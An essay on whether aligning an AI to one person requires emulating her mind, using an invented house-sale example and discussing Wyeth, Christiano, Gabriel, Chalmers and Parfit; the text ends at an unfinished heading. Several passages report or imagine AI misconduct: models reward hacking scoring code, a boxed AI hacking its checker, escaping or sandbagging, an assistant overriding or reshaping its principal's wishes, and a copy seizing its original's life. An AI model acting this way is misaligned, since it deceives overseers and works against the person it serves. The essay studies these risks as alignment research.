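# Does aligning an AI to a person require a detailed model of that person's mind?

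## What does it mean to align an AI to one person, and what counts as a model of them?

AI alignment is the project of making artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with what people intend or value. Much of the writing on it concerns humanity at large, or a society whose members disagree. In a smaller version of the problem, an AI acts for one person, its *principal*, and ought to act as she would want. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this single-principal alignment in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. It sets aside the dispute over whose values should count and leaves the question of how much the AI has to know about its principal.

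People disagree widely about how closely an AI must model a person to be aligned with her. Cole Wyeth, in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), suspects that in practice the only way to align a smarter agent with a person is to build it around an *emulation* of her, a program that reproduces her thinking closely enough to respond as she would in new situations. Others think it would be enough for the agent to learn a few of her preferences, or to ask her before acting.

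An invented case helps distinguish the options. Ana's mother died in March and left her a house two hours' drive away. Ana told her AI assistant to sell it for whatever it could get, gave it authority to sign, and went hiking in the mountains without a phone. A family has now offered 390,000 and would live in the house, while a developer has offered 420,000 and would knock it down. Both offers expire on Friday. The AI could also let them expire and keep the house for her.

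### What the AI might be faithful to

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things an AI could align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. He mostly has one person and one AI in mind, so the list applies directly to Ana.

If the AI follows Ana's instruction to the letter, it takes the developer's money. Gabriel worries that an AI will take instructions this literally. King Midas got what he asked for, and so did the researchers who trained a program to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners, where it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Ana's *intention* was perhaps to get a good price from someone who would live in the house. Gabriel thinks an AI may need a complete model of human language and interaction to see that,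 including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. That is a lot of knowledge, but hardly any of it is about Ana. Intentions also don't cover every case. Ana may have formed none about developers, and the ones she did form may rest on a mistake.

Her *revealed preferences* are the ones her behaviour shows. Since the funeral Ana has driven to the house every Sunday, and she still pays to heat it. Maybe she wants to keep it, or maybe she cannot face clearing it out. Gabriel points to the known difficulty that many different goals could make the same behaviour the best thing to do. He adds that behaviour is informative only about choices people actually face, and Ana has never had to decide whether to sell her mother's house before. *Informed preferences* are what she would want if she were rational and had the facts, for instance if she had read the surveyor's report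 on the roof. This is probably nearest to what people mean by acting on someone's values. It is also very demanding, because nobody can observe these preferences and the AI has to work out what Ana would conclude from facts she does not have.

Acting in Ana's *interests* means doing what is objectively best for her. This might take little insight into her mind, since the AI could work out much of it from her bank balance and some general knowledge about debt and grief. *Values* concern what the AI morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. If Ana promised her mother to keep the house in the family, the promise counts even if breaking it would suit her.

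Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these, and developers mix them too. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to attend to a principal's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. I suspect that much of the disagreement about how closely an AI must model a person is disagreement about which of these targets the AI should be aligned to.

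Whatever the target is, someone has to set it in advance. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) compares this to negligence law, where courts judge an act by what a person could have known at the time. Without a target set in advance, almost any bad result can be called "unintended" in hindsight. If Ana cries over the sale a year from now, that alone does not prove that the AI misunderstood her.

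### Trying to do what she wants

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defines alignment by the AI's motives. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he writes that an AI is aligned with a person, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He called this *intent alignment* in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

An AI can meet this definition and still be wrong about what the person wants. Christiano gives the example of an assistant who buys apples for H, believing H likes them, when H prefers oranges. He counts the assistant as aligned. Philosophers would say that the assistant aims at what H wants *de dicto* (whatever that turns out to be) but misses what H wants *de re* (the oranges). Similarly, an AI that sells to the developer because it mistakenly believes Ana cares only about money is still aligned with Ana.

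Christiano says that an assistant who knew everything about H would be a better assistant but not a more aligned one, so on his definition the dispute about emulation is about competence. That definition doesn't help Ana much, because an AI that is trying to do what she wants could still misjudge it and have a bulldozer in her garden when she returns from the mountains. Christiano allows that a broader definition would be defensible, and he considers "what H wants" an even murkier phrase than "trying". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes another usage, with no reference to motives, in which an AI is aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. For the emulation dispute, alignment has to mean both that the AI means well by Ana and that it is nearly always right about what she wants.

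### Four levels of detail

The least an AI could have is a *pointer*: the phrase "whatever Ana wants", together with some way of identifying Ana and getting her answer. Proposals built on deference start here, including corrigibility (a disposition to accept correction) and assistance games (formal settings in which an AI must learn a person's goals by interacting with her). A pointer is hard to improve on while Ana is reachable. The AI describes the two offers, she picks one, and if she later changes her mind, the AI changes course. Christiano would have the AI weigh how much the decision matters to her, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be. For a house, these considerations clearly favour asking. But Ana has no phone, and if the AI can't reach her, a pointer leaves it only a default, such as letting both offers lapse.

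A person may also not have a preference to report yet. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they were to imagine buying. All of them needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature before stating a preference. Examples led to a preference in 85% of the cases where people asked for them, and explanations in 75%. The study was small and counted any written preference as a success. Still, if people have to work out what they want in a sweater, Ana may well not know what she wants done with the house until she is in the kitchen with the boxes.

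One step up, the AI holds a set of *preference weights*. The usual form is a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is by the principal's lights. Preference learning means estimating such a rule from a person's choices, ratings or comparisons. A very small one for Ana might be

score = price + *w* × (1 if the house stays standing, 0 if not),

where *w* is the amount of money that saving the house is worth to her. The family's offer scores 390,000 + *w* and the developer's 420,000, so the AI should choose the family whenever *w* is above 30,000. It need not know whether the true figure is 50,000 or 200,000. For a choice between two offers, a crude picture of Ana can be quite enough.

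The rule works poorly for the third option, keeping the house, because it has no term for the Sunday visits or the promise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that reward functions that add up scores moment by moment cannot easily express a wish to keep a promise, because the value of keeping it depends on what someone said years ago. A single score also assumes an exchange rate between money and memory, which Ana may not have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think such rules suit narrow settings like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people trade one thing against another without much distress. For unfamiliar choices, they want the AI to understand the reasons from which a person forms her preferences.

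Weights also transfer poorly between situations. *PairPref* (2026) gave eight language models a user's known preference and two situations, only one of which called for it. In 71 to 92% of the scored pairs, the models' written answers applied the preference in both situations. For example, one user drank only hand-poured single-origin coffee. At a counter that served coffee only from an urn, the model advised going without and visiting another shop later.

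A *predictor* takes a description of a situation and returns what Ana would do in it, without using explicit weights. Developers can build one by imitation learning, which means training a system on records of a person's behaviour until it reproduces that behaviour. A good predictor might capture things nobody would think to put in a formula, such as Ana's refusal to do business with a man who was rude to her on the phone. It captures her lapses just as accurately. If Ana is signing whatever will get a caller off the line this spring, an AI that relies on a perfect forecast will be given a decision she would regret. Her emails and receipts may also contain nothing that resembles this sale, in which case the forecast is a guess.

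The most detailed model is an *emulation*. Whole brain emulation would produce one by scanning a brain and simulating its parts; Wyeth also considers a program that gradually learns the person from outside. The AI could give Ana's emulation the surveyor's report, her mother's letters and a quiet simulated month, and then ask for its view. Where Ana has no settled wish, the emulation could form one roughly as she would have, which the simpler models can't be relied on to do. But it would also have her grief and her bad arithmetic. It would begin to differ from her as soon as their experiences did, and since it remembers growing up in that house, it might have its own wishes about the place. Much of its detail would also be unnecessary, and Wyeth grants that an AI has no use for how a person bends her wrist when flossing.

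There is no sharp line between a predictor and an emulation. A predictor that stayed right about Ana in every new situation would count as an emulation by the definition above, however it worked internally. A pointer can be combined with any of the others. For example, an AI can aim at whatever Ana wants and use weights or forecasts as its current best guess about what that is.

### Having a model, using it, and caring

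An AI can have a good model of someone and not use it to make decisions. One way to check whether an AI uses its model of Ana is to change what it has stored about her and see whether its choice changes. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) measured something close to this in *Know It, Act on It*. They gave 16 systems conversations from 50 fictional users, then tested each of 1,000 preferences twice, once by asking for it outright and once by setting a task where it ought to matter. The paper opens with the example of an assistant that correctly stores a user's peanut allergy, then recommends pad thai topped with crushed peanuts. The best systems acted on no more than about two-thirds of the preferences they could recall, and systems did worst on health and therapy-related preferences. Because of this gap, a test of what an AI *knows* about Ana can badly overstate how well it will act for her. Stronger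 models have since appeared, so the gap may have narrowed.

The opposite fault is acting on a false model. In one case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant made a suggestion about audiobooks, and the user changed the subject to her passport. The memory software recorded the suggestion as her preference, and all four agents in the test later made a purchase based on it without checking. Similarly, if Ana's assistant had once suggested selling and Ana had replied by asking about the weather, its notes might now list selling as her preference.

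An AI may also use its knowledge of a person in ways she would not want. A con man may understand Ana better than her friends do, and his decisions depend on what he knows. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the same models showed that they knew users did not want this. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes the general possibility as "the genie knows but doesn't care". More detail about Ana would not fix this problem, which is also hard to test for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that scientists still largely lack an understanding of what goals, if any, today's systems have, so alignment research in practice looks at behaviour.

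### How much is enough

Some tasks require only a simple model of the person. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded the employees' belongings for them without asking them to approve the deals. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants were broadly satisfied. One man received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which suggests that a short interview can capture a person's tastes but miss what they need. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, though, and the stakes were low, with a median item price of $12.

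People's satisfaction turned out to be a poor measure of how well their agent had done. In trial runs of the same market, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model, which on average sold the same item for $2.68 less and paid $2.45 more when buying. People rated the fairness of its deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.05 for the stronger model. So "close enough" needs a standard other than the principal's satisfaction, perhaps how often the AI's choice matches the one she would endorse and how much she loses when it doesn't. With such a standard, we can ask precisely which level of detail an AI needs (pointer, weights, predictor or emulation), for which tasks, and for how close a fit.

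## Why might aligning an AI to a person amount to emulating them?

Cole Wyeth thinks that only an emulation, the most detailed kind of model, is likely to be enough to align an AI much smarter than its principal. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* is partly an argument for this view and partly a plan for building such an AI. Wyeth knows of no airtight mathematical argument for or against his view, and some parts of it are much stronger than others.

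### The faster copy

Wyeth first imagines that someone scans his brain and runs the copy on a computer, much faster than the original. He expects that the copy would still want to protect his family, save the world from catastrophe and learn whether P = NP, a question about which problems computers can solve quickly. He also expects that it would feel attached to him, and he would want it to succeed. If he forced the copy to work constantly for no reward, he thinks it might try to break out and take over his life, since it would remember that life as its own. But he says he would never exploit a copy, and he half-seriously practises for the situation by not squashing bugs.

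If he is right about himself, a smarter agent can be almost perfectly aligned with a less intelligent one. He hypothesizes that this is essentially the only way to achieve such alignment.

That second step is much bigger than the first. The copy shows at most that one route exists, and only if Wyeth has predicted his own behaviour correctly. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so his prediction is untested. His evidence that there is no other route is that he has never seen a convincing alignment plan except uploading, although many smart people have looked for one. That is some evidence, but people also failed for centuries to build a flying machine before anyone succeeded.

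Wyeth splits his view into four claims.

| Claim | What it says | Wyeth's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Weak upload sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. | Confident that it is true |
| Strong upload sufficiency | An emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, and can even act purely on the wishes she had before the upload. | Roughly true of some people, false of others |
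| Weak upload necessity | In practice it is very difficult to make a smarter agent that is aligned with a typical person, unless its makers build it, openly or implicitly, around an emulation of her. | His central hypothesis |
| Strong upload necessity | Nobody can make a perfectly aligned successor that is not an emulation. | Plausible, with a decent chance of holding for nearly everyone |

He calls the view that emulating a person is both necessary and sufficient for alignment with them "uploadism", and considers it only as strong as the weaker of those two claims. He is surer of necessity than of sufficiency, because no law of nature forces people to cooperate with their own copies. Only the necessity claims bear on how much of a person an AI has to model.

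The word "implicitly" makes weak necessity hard to define precisely. Wyeth's example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a well-known kind of assistance game. If such a system worked extremely well, he would expect its decisions to depend on a model of the principal that grew into a full emulation, even if nobody had set out to build one. He predicts this only for the projects that succeed. The prediction is testable, at least in principle. If an AI held only a few thousand preference weights for Ana and still judged correctly what she would want in many strange situations, that would be evidence against his prediction. Confirming it would require showing that a detailed model of Ana is central to how the AI decides, and not just that the AI has one, since a powerful AI might model everyone it meets.

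### An unfinished copy

Without the technology to scan a brain, Wyeth would have a program gradually build a model of the person, which is the "more steps" in his title. The program observes what she does and draws on psychology and the physics and chemistry of brains. Throughout, it acts on its best guess about her interests and keeps refining that guess. In the limit, the model is complete and the program behaves like an emulation of her.

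A 2026 proposal, *Guardian Angels*, applies a similar idea to personal language models. These models would try to emulate a user's values and preferences, which may be much less than the user's whole mind. The aim is to amplify the user, not to replace them, for productivity and for protection against other people's AI systems.

The danger comes midway through the process. Suppose that by April Ana's AI has learned that she likes a good price and hates paperwork, but has not noticed her Sunday visits to the house. If it treats this incomplete model of her as final, it will sell the house to the developer, and it may treat her protests as an obstacle to getting the best price. Wyeth wants the program to represent itself as a partial upload and to have the goal of being completed by someone. That goal gives it a reason to keep Ana alive and to let her correct it, so it needs to be corrigible.

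Wyeth thinks this need goes away once the copy is complete. A program that contained all of Ana could raise any objection she could, so it would learn nothing new from her corrections. An instant scan would skip the unfinished stage, and he tentatively suggests that corrigibility would then be completely unnecessary.

Even a finished copy of Ana seems to have a reason to listen to her. Somebody has to judge when the copy is finished, and a program that has missed the Sunday visits can't detect the omission. Ana also keeps changing, and Wyeth expects a one-off copy to drift away from its original unless it keeps studying that person. If he is right, Ana's corrections remain useful for as long as she lives.

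### Why a smaller model might not be enough

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, an earlier work on the goals of advanced AI, treats human values as difficult to specify. It considers only AI built from scratch, not AI based on a human mind. Wyeth sees the difficulty of specifying values as a reason to return to the human mind. He suspects that one person's values are about as complex as her whole mind, so "you pretty much have to execute the human's mind" to evaluate them exactly.

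A person's values may depend on more memories than any short list could capture. Ana's dislike of the developer, for example, might depend on what her mother used to say about the neighbours, on a car park that replaced her school, and on how tired she is of the drive, and each of these has further memories behind it. Wyeth allows for exceptions, such as a strict utilitarian who wants only to satisfy as many preferences as possible, and whose values mostly follow from that one rule. But he thinks that even such people usually care a bit extra about themselves and those close to them, which makes the rule much more complicated.

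Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure from computer science, makes the premise more precise. Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that produces x. Wyeth's premise is then roughly

K(Ana's values) ≈ K(Ana's mind).

It follows that any program that stores Ana's values in full must be about as long as one that stores her mind. But the first program need not contain the second, just as two novels can be the same length without sharing a chapter. To conclude that the program must contain a copy of her mind, Wyeth also needs to claim that the only way to reach Ana's verdicts is through her own thinking. That may be true of a verdict she has not yet reached, such as how she will feel about the house after a quiet month there, but it is less plausible for her settled opinions.

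The word "exactly" also matters, because an approximate picture is enough to answer many questions correctly, as it was for the choice between Ana's two offers. Complexity therefore supports strong necessity, which concerns perfect alignment, better than it supports weak necessity.

Wyeth also suggests that values refer to the person who holds them. He wants to solve mathematical problems himself for the next ten thousand years, and it would not satisfy him if somebody else solved them. He thinks such indexical values come naturally to any mind too small to represent the whole world. Such a mind has to reason about itself, with thoughts like "I am probably wrong about this kind of thing". Its picture of the world therefore refers to itself, and its values develop from that picture. A powerful copy of Wyeth that proved theorems would satisfy his values far better than a powerful stranger proving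 them.

But someone can serve an indexical value without sharing it. Suppose Ana wants to live in her mother's house herself. An emulation of Ana in a simulated house does not give her that, unless she counts the emulation as herself. An ordinary assistant can turn down both offers, get the roof mended and hand her the keys. Wyeth nearly concedes this when he allows that an outside AI could satisfy him by uploading him right away. Indexical values give some people a reason to want to become the powerful agent, but that hardly shows that only a copy could help. Such values can even count against the copy, because Wyeth accepts that someone has to "re-center" a person's values on her emulation, and that this can fail when the values are highly indexical.

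The variety of tasks is a better reason to think that alignment amounts to emulation. An AI that only sells Ana's house needs to know a few things about her. One that runs her affairs for years also has to answer her brother's letters, choose a headstone, and decide whether a call from the hospital is worth waking her for. Each task depends on different facts about her, and nobody can list in advance the facts that will never matter. Even the bend of her wrist when flossing, which Wyeth sets aside, would matter to an AI designing her a toothbrush. Over enough tasks, the AI might end up modeling most of her.

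The AI would not need the whole model at once, though. If Ana were available, it could ask her what she thinks about headstones when it had to choose one. The argument is strongest for an AI that acts alone and quickly in situations she has never faced, because it must already have modeled the relevant part of her mind.

So a lot depends on whether the AI could simply consult Ana, using what the previous section called a pointer. Wyeth grants that a pointer to him is probably a lot simpler than a model of him. In the notation above, K(Ana's values | Ana), the length of the shortest program that can find Ana's values when it can consult her, may be small even if K(Ana's values) is huge. But Wyeth thinks a pointer is very difficult to construct, whereas he can see how to construct a model by imitation learning.

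"Whatever Ana wants" is a short phrase because people already know how to identify Ana and what counts as her wanting something. A machine in training receives emails, clicks and signatures, and it might learn to aim for Ana's signature, which it could forge. Imitation learning has a related problem, because the learner has to imitate Ana without also having to predict the world around her. In a note he later added to his post, Wyeth calls this the biggest obstacle to his proposal. Weak necessity therefore rests largely on a guess about which unsolved engineering problem is easier, imitating Ana or building a reliable pointer to what she wants. If someone does build such a pointer, weak necessity looks false, at least for an AI whose principal is around to answer.

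### Altruists, parents and friends

People care about each other all the time without running copies of each other. Wyeth raises this objection himself and takes three examples.

He says most altruists care less about other people than those people care about themselves. But a truly selfless altruist may be roughly aligned with many other selfless altruists without any of them emulating another. He accepts this as a potential counterexample, but suspects that each of them would build a slightly different ideal world. That reply preserves strong necessity, because even small differences prevent a perfect match. The example doesn't threaten weak necessity, which concerns typical people, because selfless altruists are rare. It does show that two agents can agree by caring about the same thing in the outside world, without either modelling the other closely, but most people's values are not like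 that.

Wyeth denies that parents are truly aligned with their children. He thinks parents impose values on their children through socialisation, and the children's wish for approval makes the result look like alignment. He adds that parents have very sophisticated mental models of their children. This last point is his weakest, because a sophisticated model is still far from an emulation, and many parents go on helping grown children whose choices they would never have made. A mother with a newborn has even less information, mostly crying and a few other signals, yet she usually cares for the baby well. Admittedly, she is serving the baby's interests, which are easier to know from outside than an adult's values. Wyeth's remark about socialisation also suggests an unpleasant possibility for AI, that an assistant might bring about agreement with Ana by changing her values.

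He thinks friendship supports his view, because the closeness of a friendship is "essentially the detail of mutual mental simulation". Close friends do usually know each other well, but this may be a result of caring about each other and spending time together. Rivals can know each other well too. And even the closest friend couldn't stand in for Ana in every new situation.

Another point in Wyeth's favor is that friends and parents start with a human brain. A friend who wonders how Ana feels about the house can imagine losing her own mother, and so gets much of her model of Ana without having to learn it. An AI has to get that knowledge some other way. Friends also have limited power, so their mistakes tend to be small. The three examples show that an agent can care about someone, and act fairly well for her, with a partial model, but not that a partial model would be safe in a superintelligence.

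Wyeth's remaining counterexamples involve AI that people lock in a box. People could give an isolated superintelligence mathematical statements and run the proofs it returned through an automated checker, so the system would be useful without containing anything about its user. Wyeth fears that the superintelligence might hack the checker, escape through a side channel, or fail on purpose in a pattern that misled people about its abilities. He concedes that a boxed agent only slightly smarter than humans is a counterexample to the strong version of his view, but he thinks it matters little in practice because he can't see how anyone would verify that the agent was no smarter than expected. More simply, it matters little for Ana because no automated checker can determine whether she should keep the house, whereas a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who asked for it.

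### Wei Dai's objection

In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, traced strong necessity to a premise in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any facts make them true. Dai had described six metaethical positions in an earlier post, *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, and expressed uncertainty about which is right. Two of them are relevant here.

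On one view, no facts settle what everyone should value, but there are facts about how to turn a person's emotions, drives and circular preferences into consistent preferences. On a second view, there are no such facts either, and a person can only think until she makes up her mind, in a way that depends on her psychology. Suppose Ana prefers keeping her house to selling it to a family, and prefers selling to the family to selling to a developer, but on days when she looks at the roofer's bill, she prefers selling to the developer to keeping the house. If the first view is right, there is a correct way to break this circle, and an AI that knew the rule could apply it for her. If the second is right, only Ana's own thinking can break it, so an AI could find the answer without her only by running something very like her mind.

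Wyeth replied that the second view is basically right. Dai then asked whether anyone should rest an alignment plan on it, since philosophers disagree widely and are unlikely to settle the matter in time. Dai added that the first view could reverse the conclusion. If there is a correct rule, an emulation of Ana might lack the philosophical ability to find it, or might not care to look. If so, a perfectly aligned successor to Ana could not be an emulation.

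Wyeth answered that his plan does not depend on the premise. He wants to upload many people, and perhaps eventually everyone. If there is a correct way to complete one's values, he thinks some of the uploads may find it, or may build an AI that finds it once the present danger has passed. If nobody can find it, he thinks every plan is hopeless. Dai still worried about what mistaken uploads might do with the resources of stars or galaxies, and wanted a long pause in AI development so that people could work on the philosophy first.

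This is a reasonable defence of the plan, since making emulations could be a good idea whichever view is true. But Dai was disputing the claim that emulations are necessary, and that objection succeeds. If there are facts about how to turn Ana's muddle into preferences, an AI could in principle know them without being a copy of her. Even if the second view is true, Wyeth can't conclude that an emulation is always necessary, because the living Ana can do the thinking. An emulation becomes necessary only when she is unavailable or too slow for the decisions the AI has to make.

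### Older versions of the idea

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines an AI's goal in terms of a person's mind. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a process that would work out the goal, instead of writing the goal down. Christiano's version imagines a person, specified by a mathematical description of her brain, in an environment where she has an unlimited computer and can think for as long as she likes. The AI's goal is whatever she eventually decides on. Christiano offered this as the first precise goal, to his knowledge, that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

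Wyeth's emulation would run and make decisions, but Christiano's appears only in the definition of the AI's goal. The AI never has to run the emulation, and would lack the resources to. It only has to reason about what the person would conclude, much as Ana's friends can be sure, without simulating a century of her reflections, that she would never choose to torture anyone. The definition is a pointer to an emulation, which suggests that an AI could defer to a complete model of someone without containing a working one.

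The drawback is that the AI might be unable to do the reasoning. If the brain data were encrypted, people would still know that the person it came from opposed torture, because they know what people are like. An AI that could not decrypt it, and knew nothing else about people, would not know this. Unencrypted brain data might be nearly as hard to interpret for an AI with modest computing power. It would probably first have to learn about people by watching or asking them.

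In *Mind Uploading* (2014), excerpted from a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a gradual way to upload a mind to a computer. Tiny devices enter the brain, and each attaches itself to a neuron and learns to simulate it. Once the simulation is good enough, the device replaces the neuron. This continues until a computer does everything the brain did. Suppose the process replaces 1% of Dave's brain each month, and call the result after *n* months Dave*ₙ*. If Dave*ₙ*₊₁ is the same person as Dave*ₙ* at every step, then Dave₁₀₀, who has no biological brain left, is still Dave. Chalmers finds it very plausible that Dave survives, though one could object that survival comes in degrees and that Dave survives a little less each month.

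Wyeth's learning program partly resembles these devices. In both cases, a machine learns to imitate a living original, takes over once the imitation is good enough, and ends up working as the original did. The resemblance is weakest partway through. After 37 months, the remaining 63% of Dave's own brain still works, so he behaves just as he would have anyway. A program that has learned 37% of Ana has no brain to supply the rest and must fill the gaps with guesses, which is why it needs corrigibility and Dave₃₇ does not. Imitation is also easier for the devices because each can check its output against a single neuron, while a program that sees only Ana's behaviour has to choose among many inner workings that could have produced it.

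Wyeth's program also lacks the continuity that reassures Chalmers. He compares gradual uploading to a ship whose crew replaces its planks one at a time, which most people would call the same ship throughout. Wyeth's program is more like a second ship built alongside the first. It is closer to what Chalmers calls reconstructive uploading, in which a superintelligent AI rebuilds a person from brain scans, videos, writings and other people's memories of her. He thinks even limited records might help a great deal, because human minds share so much structure that the records would rule out most alternatives.

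Philosophers disagree about whether a copy like this would be the same person. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38% leaned towards the view that someone teletransported into a body made of new matter would survive, and 31% towards the view that she would die. The case is harder when the original is still alive. Chalmers imagines that Dave is copied, leaving BioDave, who keeps the old brain, and DigiDave, who wakes up in the computer. He finds it natural to say that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends.

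Chalmers's question of whether he would survive is different from Ana's question of whether the copy would act for her. A program might sell the house exactly as she would wish even if it were unconscious and not a person, while a conscious copy with all her memories of the house might want to keep it for itself.

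## Would an emulation act for the person it was copied from?

Suppose a clinic scans Ana's brain and produces an exact copy of her mind, with all her memories, temperament and opinions. Wyeth would expect the copy to care about Ana at least a little (weak sufficiency), though perhaps not to be almost perfectly aligned with her (strong sufficiency). The copy knows everything Ana knows about herself, so if it fails to act for her, the cause must be something other than ignorance.

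### The same wish in two heads

Ana and her copy both think, "I want to live in my mother's house," but "I" refers to a different person in each case. The copy would get its wish if it moved in, perhaps in a robot body, even if Ana didn't.

The conflict is sharpest for a purely selfish value. Suppose Ana and her copy each want above all to go on living, and the money from the house will pay for either an operation for Ana or the computers that run the copy. Their values are identical, but each wants the money spent on its own survival. A purely impersonal value causes no such conflict. If all they want is for the house to stay standing, either can leave the decision to the other.

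Most people's values are a mixture. Suppose Ana and the copy both judge outcomes by this rule, where each bracket counts as 1 if true and 0 if false:

score = 5 × (the house stays standing) + 3 × (I live in it) + 1.5 × (my double lives in it)

| Outcome | Ana's score | The copy's score |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knocks the house down | 0 | 0 |
| The family buys it | 5 | 5 |
| Ana lives in it | 8 | 6.5 |
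| The copy lives in it | 6.5 | 8 |

Ana can safely let the copy choose between the two offers, since she and the copy both prefer the family, but she can't safely let it decide whether she or it gets the house. Because of its affection for Ana, the copy would rather see her in the house than the family. That is roughly the result expected under weak sufficiency. For strong sufficiency in its most demanding form, the copy would have to use Ana's column instead of its own. Wyeth thinks some people would be sentimental enough about their originals to do this, even to the point of acting as a "slave".

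### Would the copy think of Ana as itself?

The conflict would disappear if the copy regarded Ana's future as its own. The philosopher Derek Parfit argues in *Personal Identity* (1971) that identity matters less than people think. He discusses a case in which surgeons divide a man's brain and transplant each half into a new body. Both of the people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life.

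People have survived with half a brain, so the man would presumably survive if surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other. It is hard to see how he could die just because the other half was successfully transplanted too. He can't be only one of the two resulting people, since nothing favours either, and they are too separate to count as one person. Parfit concludes that the man is identical to neither, but that his relation to each contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. Parfit (1993) later argued more briefly that identity cannot be what matters in survival, because what matters can hold between one person and two, and identity cannot. Gustafsson (2017) thinks the argument fails against the view Parfit meant to attack, but develops a version that he thinks works.

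If Parfit is right, Ana has a reason on Sunday night to care about the copy's future much as she cares about her own. But alignment depends on whether the copy will care about Ana *after* the scan, and Parfit's account is less helpful on that question. He treats the two people who wake up as separate, and he says that psychological continuity runs in only one direction in time, so neither is continuous with the other. By Wednesday, the copy and the Ana in the mountains are more like twins who remember the same childhood. *Fission, sameness, and survival* disputes this, arguing that under Parfit's own definitions the two are continuous with each other. That would give the copy more reason to care about Ana, but a criticism of Parfit's theory is not evidence about how copies would feel.

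Parfit (1987) also imagines a case in which the original stays alive for a while. He meets his replica and learns that he himself is about to die. The replica tells him not to worry, because it will look after his children and write the book he has planned. Parfit thinks he should regard this as about as good as ordinary survival. But the replica is reassuring because the original is dying. A healthy man might be alarmed to meet someone who feels that he is the father of the man's children and intends to write the man's book.

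One of Parfit's footnotes suggests a problem for anyone who wants to copy herself to get a helper. A man torn between duty and desire might plan to divide into two people, so that one does his duty and the other does as he likes. Parfit points out that the one left with the duty would face the same dilemma. Ana may intend her copy to do the paperwork while she hikes, but the copy will remember packing its boots and will probably want to hike too.

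Perhaps a copy that accepted Parfit's view would be less possessive. In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, he suggests that giving up the ordinary idea of a self may weaken people's concern for their own futures, which would lower the 3 in Ana's rule. But in the earlier article he asks whether the same change would weaken love and loyalty towards particular people, which would lower the 1.5.

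Parfit may also be wrong about identity. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, compares the question to fatherhood before genetics, when people could reasonably have thought that there was nothing more to being a father than acting as one. Scientists then found a further fact that many people care about, and Kent thinks they might do the same for identity. Even so, Ana couldn't use a correct theory of identity to predict what her copy will do, because that depends on how the copy sees her, whether or not its view is correct.

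### Eleven years by Friday

Even a copy that began wholly devoted to Ana might not stay that way. If it runs a thousand times faster than a brain, it will live through about eleven years in the four days Ana spends walking, from Monday morning until the offers expire on Friday. In that time it could get over the funeral or brood on it.

Parfit's distinction between connectedness and continuity helps describe this change. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering a particular day or still carrying out an old plan. Continuity needs only an overlapping chain of memories and intentions. Parfit thinks connectedness matters more, and it fades with time. After enough years, the copy would be what he calls a "descendant self" of Monday's Ana, related to her somewhat as she is to a distant ancestor.

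One commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* objected that his values had changed in ten years and that a fast copy of him would quickly diverge. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the way their values change, so drift isn't necessarily bad. He said he feels protective of the person he was 10 or 15 years ago and can't imagine wanting that person dead. The commenter thought this endorsement was mostly a tautology, since people judge their new values by those same values. He guessed that only about 10% of it reflected changes the earlier person would have accepted, and said he could imagine being horrified by the person he would be in a few hundred years. Wyeth insisted that his past self endorses his current one, and that adult minds are much more stable than children's.

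The commenter makes the stronger argument in this exchange, though his percentages are guesses. Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* contains a good test case, which *Parfit and the Russians* discusses. A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. As Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) recounts, he asks her to regard the man he becomes, if he loses these ideals, "only as his corrupted later self". Years later he loses them and asks her to revoke the document. The older man presumably endorses the change in his values, which is what the younger man feared.

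In Ana's case, only her own endorsement counts. A copy that came to think the house was just bricks might be happy with its new outlook and still sell to the developer against her wishes. Wyeth's protectiveness towards his younger self is better evidence, but only for weak sufficiency. A woman of forty can be very fond of the girl she was at fifteen without letting that girl's preferences decide where she lives. Wyeth suspects that strong sufficiency usually decays into weak sufficiency over time, or perhaps into something worse.

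Shorter runs would reduce drift. Wyeth mentions running an emulation for only twenty seconds, to warn the person it was copied from about a line of reasoning that she would soon regret. Ana's clinic could start a fresh copy from Monday's scan for each decision, give it an hour with the papers and then switch it off. This would largely solve the problem, but it would end a copy's life after every decision.

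### Torture, boredom and servitude

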